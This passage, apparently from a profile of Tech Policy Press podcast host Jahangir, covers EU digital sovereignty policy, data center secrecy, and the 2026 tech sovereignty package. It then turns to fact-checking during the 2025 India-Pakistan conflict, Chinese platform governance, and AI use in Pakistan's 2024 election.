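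Jahangir discussed the contradiction with Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute and Julia Smakman of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which both study the social effects of AI. According to Tech Policy Press' published description of the episode, *What Is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push?* (2025), she wanted to explore what kind of sovereignty Europe is building if the Omnibus appears to weaken protections and shift power toward large technology companies. The description does not include the guests' answers. Civil society groups were calling the Omnibus proposals the "biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history".

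The Commission argued that companies and authorities needed the changes to put the laws into practice. It also had a political mandate, since EU leaders had called in October 2024 for urgent work on the problems Draghi and Letta described, according to a Council press release that EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, reposted.

Simplification could also strengthen European sovereignty. Google can afford a large legal department and a small European competitor can't, so complicated rules may protect the companies Europe wants to depend on less. But looser rules would benefit the same companies. A narrower definition of personal data, for example, is worth most to whoever has the most data. The Omnibus's effect on sovereignty therefore varies from one change to another. The US government was pressing the EU to weaken its digital laws at the time, which hurt the Commission's case by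 making simplification hard to tell apart from a concession.

At CPDP, Paul De Hert told Jahangir about a problem that European ownership would not solve. Many people fear the planned digital euro and the digital wallet, an app for identity documents and certificates. Both are European public projects, but De Hert said people had seen during the pandemic how quickly such tools could become instruments of state surveillance. They wanted to know whether they could opt out, and he thought officials weren't answering. In his view, European data protection law is fairly good on transparency but gives ordinary people almost no say in decisions.

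### The secrecy clause for data centers

European governments know little about the infrastructure they want to control. Nico Schmidt of Investigate Europe, a team of investigative reporters, told Jahangir that many national authorities could not say how many data centers their countries had. Some studies that the European Commission cites take their figures from an admittedly incomplete list on a website that one person apparently runs.

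The EU's 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive was supposed to fill some of these gaps by requiring data center operators to report their water consumption, energy sources and other figures. While the Commission was writing the detailed rules, Microsoft and the trade association DigitalEurope proposed an article to keep all the figures confidential. Schmidt and a colleague found that article in the final text almost word for word, with one typo corrected.

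In most countries, operators enter the figures for each site on an EU website, and national authorities can see those for their own country. Journalists could normally request the figures under laws on access to environmental information, but the clause rules that out. Schmidt said the Commission had also emailed national governments at least once, urging them not to release the data. The senior legal scholars he consulted all thought this blanket exclusion conflicted with existing law, and 35 members of Parliament wrote to the Commission asking it to end the secrecy.

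Schmidt learned off the record that the Commission feared operators would stop reporting if the figures became public. He found this astonishing because reporting is compulsory. The fear is understandable, since many operators already fail to report and authorities have rarely acted against them, but that is a reason to enforce the law. The Commission was preparing new rules that would put some information on a label for each data center but leave most of the secrecy in place.

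The Netherlands collects the data itself and, unusually, published its spreadsheets. Christiaan van Veen's think tank, Leitmotiv, analyzed the 2024 spreadsheets and estimated that about 160 data centers had to report, but the authorities received only 104 reports. The reported electricity use totaled less than one terawatt-hour, about a fifth of the national statistics office's calculation for the industry. Of 27 sites that gave no electricity figure, 24 ultimately belonged to American companies. This suggests that American owners are less willing to report, although the American share of all Dutch sites would help show how strong that evidence is.

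Leitmotiv also found that the data centers that did report were using, on average, a third of their electrical capacity. Van Veen described them as two-thirds empty and questioned whether Europe needed so many more. The figure is a weak guide to the whole industry because the reports leave out about four-fifths of the electricity, and so may leave out the biggest and busiest sites. Van Veen also has a position to defend, since Leitmotiv wants an EU-wide moratorium on large new data centers. Still, the Commission was planning a huge expansion without better figures, and secrecy made it harder for outsiders to check whether it was needed.

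Secrecy can also backfire on the companies. Meta once planned a huge data center in the Dutch village of Zeewolde. Van Veen said residents were especially angry about how little anyone told them. The dispute heavily affected the local elections. Meta moved the project to Spain, and the Dutch government banned such sites in all but two places. Schmidt thought European operators might gain from openness, because public bodies could then compare data centers before choosing one, though those operators had not spoken up much.

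### The June 2026 package

On 3 June 2026, three days after the data center episode came out, the European Commission proposed its European Technological Sovereignty Package. In *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), von der Leyen argued that hospitals and energy grids are too important for Europe to rely on outsiders for the technology behind them. The package contains two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), plus a strategy for open source software and a roadmap for AI in the energy system.

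The Chips Act 2.0 would support the design and manufacture of advanced chips in Europe and limit permit procedures to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, CADA is meant to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, partly through special zones with faster permits.

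CADA would also let governments sort their cloud purchases by risk, which Zenner's answer on the CLOUD Act had not offered a way to do. Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* describes four levels of sensitivity. National governments would assess how sensitive a public service is, and cloud providers could show which level they meet.

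In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report written with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, Irion (2026) expects this system to preserve the status quo. About 70 percent of public sector activities would stay at the lowest level, outside the detailed risk assessment. The second level would still allow "sovereign cloud" services involving the big American providers. The third generally excludes foreign control, but the Commission could later make exceptions for particular countries. The sovereignty assessment does not cover hardware. The Commission, rather than an independent board, would keep national decisions consistent, which would expose them to geopolitical pressure. Zenner had heard that the Commission was split over bringing the AI Act into the tariff talks, which suggests how such pressure might work. But some of what Irion criticizes is close to what Zenner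 wanted, which was to keep American services for less sensitive work and to cooperate with trusted countries.

The American technology industry has the opposite complaint. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) sets out the objections of CCIA, a trade association for large technology companies. If Irion's 70 percent figure is right, the warning of severe market fragmentation looks exaggerated for most public contracts, though American companies could lose some of the most sensitive ones.

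The expansion of data centers might not reduce Europe's dependence either. The Commission reasons that European cloud services need somewhere to run. But SOMO's *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power* finds that American investors provide most of the financing for data centers in the EU and that planned sites depend heavily on demand from American technology companies. An American cloud company in a new European data center would still be subject to the CLOUD Act. In *The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe*, Thorne, Gomez Delgado and colleagues (2026) took up van Veen's proposal for a pause, arguing that the Commission had not shown why capacity needed to triple.

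Jahangir's question about who pays is still open. The package's figures include an extra €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centers by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and "gigafactories" (very large AI computing centers). But Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that these are mostly targets for money to "mobilise", much like Zenner's plan to rely on private investors. Open source software would get €2 billion over seven years.

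Public bodies that change cloud provider would have costs of their own. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, the Commission's internal quality reviewer, gave CADA's impact assessment a negative second opinion before letting the work proceed. In its *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), the Board asked the Commission to include the cost of moving to new services in its summary of costs and benefits.

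Both Parliament and the Council must agree to CADA, which was still in the legislative process in mid-November 2026. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members of Parliament wanted CADA to give Europe more control over essential technology and help European companies compete abroad.

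## Asia, Africa and Latin America in the interviews

None of Jahangir's known episodes is about the AI laws or national AI strategy of any country in Asia, Africa or Latin America. India hosted the AI Impact Summit, a large international meeting, in February 2026. Her episode that month was about the Digital Services Act, and Tech Policy Press lists no episode on the summit by any host. Only one of her twelve episodes is wholly about a place outside Europe, and AI is a small part of it.

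The podcast covers these regions, but Hendrix usually hosts those episodes. According to Tech Policy Press, he presented the ones on Kenya's content moderators and data workers, who label material for training AI, and on China's plan for global AI governance. In *RightsCon Organizers Take Stock of What's Next After Zambia* (Hendrix, 2026), he also interviewed the organizers of a digital rights conference, who had to cancel it after China pressed the Zambian government over Taiwanese participants.

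Jahangir's March 2025 panel on journalism had four guests, including Rina Chandran of Rest of World, a publication about technology outside the West. Tech Policy Press' *Part 2* (2025) lists the panel's questions, which covered how the rise of a "tech oligarchy" was shaping coverage outside the US and what reporters could learn from work on technology and politics in non-Western countries.

### Fact-checking the India-Pakistan conflict

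In April 2025, a deadly terrorist attack took place in Indian-administered Kashmir. India fired missiles at Pakistan on 7 May, and within days the two nuclear-armed countries had agreed to a truce and both claimed victory. On 13 May, in *Between Borders and Lies*, Jahangir (2025) interviewed Pratik Sinha from India and Asad Baig from Pakistan. Sinha is co-founder and editor of Alt News, one of India's main fact-checking websites, and Baig founded Media Matters for Democracy, a nonprofit that works on media literacy. She had interviewed both men in 2019, during the last conflict on this scale.

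Alt News usually publishes two or three stories a day, but during the fighting it published between 11 and 15. Sinha said that most of the false material on the first day came from Pakistan, but that from the second day much more came from India. Nearly all of it was crude. People posted old pictures, or footage from Gaza, Lebanon and Sudan, and said it showed the current fighting. The old pictures included photographs of crashed Indian planes that Alt News had already debunked in 2019.

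Sinha said tracing such material takes little skill, since an image or video search usually finds the original. Clips from Arma 3, a realistic war game, were an exception in 2019, because he had to watch hours of gameplay to find the exact scene. His main difficulty was the speed and volume of the material. His team also had to look at a lot of footage of dead bodies.

He had personally seen only two or three AI-generated videos. Two showed the spokesperson of Pakistan's military, and another showed a supposed Indian attack on Karachi. Global Voices' *Guns, gags, and trolls* (2025), by contrast, reports "numerous" AI-generated videos. In one, the spokesperson, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appeared to admit that Pakistan had lost two fighter jets. Boom, another Indian fact-checking site, debunked the video.

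The two accounts may not differ much. At 11 to 15 stories a day for four or five days, Alt News would have published between 44 and 75 stories, so three AI videos would be a small share even if many others were circulating. But Sinha was speaking from memory, and fact-checkers can't count fakes that nobody notices. A general's false admission could also do more harm during a conflict than a dozen old photographs.

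His estimate is also from May 2025. By February 2026, the Spanish fact-checking group Maldita had found hundreds of TikTok accounts across 18 countries posting AI-generated videos of protests that never happened. According to Tech Policy Press, the account owners mostly wanted followers and a share of TikTok's advertising money. If people will make such videos for small payments, a new conflict between India and Pakistan would probably lead to far more than three.

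Baig was more worried about television. He thought the most common false stories during the crisis came from mainstream news, when anchors announced events that had not happened and clips of the broadcasts spread online. Pakistanis tell researchers they trust journalists, so these stories were more believable than an anonymous post. He blamed the economics of the business, because most advertising money now goes to digital media and television channels survive by making material for people who watch on their phones. Sinha agreed that mainstream media had played a huge part in India too, where he said journalism "became a caricature 10 years ago".

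Governments also make doubtful claims, which a fact-checker can't settle with an image search. In 2019, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian soldiers, India bombed an alleged militant camp in Pakistan and said it had killed 300 people. According to the Reuters Institute's *Truth is the casualty*, the Reuters news agency had to obtain satellite images to check the claim, and they showed the camp virtually unchanged. Fasi Zaka, a Pakistani media commentator, told Global Voices that long-range weapons are part of the problem, because the people who fire them are far from the places they hit, which leaves room for false information.

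### What the fact-checkers wanted from platforms

Jahangir asked how the problem had changed since 2019. Sinha said "not much", except that this conflict lasted longer. Baig thought it was much worse, because support for fact-checkers had collapsed. He said Meta had withdrawn its support for fact-checking, and X had left it to users through community notes. The US government had also ended about 500 projects in Pakistan, roughly a quarter of them on disinformation. Baig's organization lost five major projects, including a fact-checking tool that 14 newsrooms had used.

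Their funding explains much of this disagreement. Alt News never took money from Meta and relies on donations, which reached a record that month. Sinha counted 10 or 11 fact-checking organizations in India, thought some still received money from Meta, and said the field had grown since 2019. When Jahangir asked whether other countries could learn from this, he mentioned subscriptions, donations from Indians abroad and grants from an Indian foundation. He didn't know whether subscriptions or donations would work in Pakistan. Indian funding isn't necessarily safer than American funding, since the foundation had legal trouble over its support for independent media.

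Baig had come to see distribution as the main problem, more than AI or even the people who make false material. He said a fact-check typically reaches one or two percent as many people as the false post, and he accused platforms of amplifying the conflict. His organization was still collecting data for a study of this. The gap in reach seems plausible, but it doesn't show how much the algorithms contribute. A correction comes later than the original and is usually duller, so fewer people would share it on any platform.

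Both men thought the companies had stopped trying. Sinha said platforms refuse to penalize false posts unless they can establish intent, which he called an excuse. Some prominent Indian accounts had spread disinformation for about ten years, and he thought platforms could easily identify and remove them. He believed they keep these accounts because posts with two or three million views help sell advertising. He regards the platforms as advertising companies, so he didn't expect them to reform and wanted people to imagine other kinds of social networks and search engines.

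The companies do remove accounts when governments ask. Sinha said X had recently withheld about 8,000, including those of senior journalists and media organizations. He said the company sometimes resisted such orders before Elon Musk bought it, but that no large technology company now wants to upset the government of a market as big as India. Baig saw a double standard, in which platforms defend free expression in general but not for content from places such as Palestine, under internal policies that outsiders can't see.

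Sinha's proposed rule against repeat offenders is simpler than a test of intent, because a platform can count how many of an account's posts have turned out to be false. Its weakness is that it would be applied by the same companies that he says never refuse the Indian government. Mohammed Zubair, the other co-founder of Alt News, spent 23 days in jail in 2022 and has six or seven cases against him. Officials who dislike his work could press a platform to treat him as an offender too. An appeal to an independent body, like those that hear disputes under the DSA, might protect him a little.

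Baig didn't want governments to regulate the platforms, because he expected them to use the power politically. He called instead for a coalition of civil society groups to press for transparency. He said the companies' local representatives have no influence over decisions and serve as a "decoy". A coalition would therefore have to reach more senior staff, and he didn't say how it could do that without government support.

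### Popular corporatism in China

Sinha described foreign companies that obey a government to keep access to its market. China's large platforms are domestic, and Daniela Stockmann of the Hertie School in Berlin and Ting Luo of the University of Birmingham argue that these platforms have a much closer relationship with the state. Hendrix, not Jahangir, interviewed them in January 2026 (transcript in Tech Policy Press' *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China*).

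In *Governing Digital China*, Stockmann and Luo call the Chinese system "popular corporatism". In political science, corporatism means that a state gives chosen organizations a role in governing and expects their cooperation in return. In their account, these organizations are companies such as Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and Sina, which have become "consultants and insiders to the state". The system is "popular" because ordinary users also have some influence. They voluntarily supply data that both the companies and the state need, so the companies have to keep them reasonably happy.

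If the authorities tell a social network to delete complaints about local officials and it deletes every one, some users will post less or leave. The company then loses data and income, and the state loses a way to learn what makes people angry. Both have a reason to leave some complaints online. This differs from the familiar picture of an all-seeing "Big Brother". Stockmann and Luo wanted to move beyond that picture, according to *Governing Digital China*, Nguyen's summary of their talk.

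Their evidence comes from extensive fieldwork and nationally representative surveys. They studied social media and commercial social credit ratings, which are companies' scores of how trustworthy a person is, under Hu Jintao and his successor, Xi Jinping. According to Sinica Podcast's *Governing Digital China*, an outline of another interview with them, they found that residents trust the state most where Alipay, the payment app that grew out of Alibaba, is most embedded. They also found that people who say they care about privacy routinely give it up for convenience.

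The Alipay finding fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Places where people use Alipay for everything may also be richer or better run, which could raise trust on its own. Some people in an authoritarian state may overstate their trust in surveys. And users have leverage over a company only if they can leave, which is hard when they need the same few apps to deal with friends, shops and public services.

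Stockmann and Luo acknowledge the repression, but they describe a balance between coercing people and winning their cooperation. In the Sinica interview, they considered which other countries might develop something similar. India doesn't fit easily, at least on Sinha's account, because its biggest social platforms are American companies that follow the government's orders without being insiders.

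### Jahangir on AI in Pakistan's election

Jahangir gives her own opinions on these regions mainly in a conversation about Pakistan. Her July 2025 appearance on the Centre for Communication Governance's podcast also covered Global Majority countries, but the published summary doesn't include her opinions.

Hendrix and Jahangir spoke in February 2024, shortly after Pakistan's general election. The authorities had barred the Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), the party of jailed former prime minister Imran Khan, from running under its own name. Its candidates ran as independents and still became the largest group in parliament, while other parties prepared to form a coalition without them.

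PTI's campaign had depended heavily on Khan, so the party used ElevenLabs software to imitate his voice in speeches it published before and after the vote. The party said Khan wrote the scripts in jail or passed on the words through his lawyers. The videos carried prominent notices that the audio was synthetic. Jahangir called this "very responsible" and thought the case was unusual because a party was using AI to get around censorship.

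She also saw risks. Many Pakistanis have little experience with digital technology, and deepfakes of Khan were circulating too. PTI disclosed in its notices that the voice was artificial, but listeners still had to take the party's word that Khan had approved the speech. The notices couldn't prove who had written the words, because a forger could copy the voice, the notice and the claim about the lawyers.

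Jahangir had asked other parties how AI had helped them. They had less money than Indian parties to advertise on social media, and told her that tools such as ChatGPT helped them write posts and make posters cheaply. PTI also connected a chatbot to Khan's Facebook page. Voters could ask it where their polling station was and, after the election, how many votes each candidate had received there.

The authorities still used more basic forms of control against the party. They blocked PTI's website and the sites where its supporters had collected evidence of vote rigging. Twitter was in its fourth day of disruption when Jahangir spoke to Hendrix, and people reported that some major VPNs, which can get around such blocks, had stopped working. On the day of the interview, Al Jazeera published her article about Pakistan's "throttled bandwidth and targeted shutdowns". Her published reporting on Pakistan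 is mostly about this kind of internet control rather than rules for AI.

Jahangir told Hendrix that neither the government nor the platforms had explained the disruption. She wanted access restored first, and then an official explanation of why the government had cut it. But she was optimistic because she thought Pakistanis had become much more aware of political manipulation. A member of PTI's social media team had told her that "you can't really lie anymore". Fifteen months later, Sinha and Baig told her about television anchors announcing events that had never happened.
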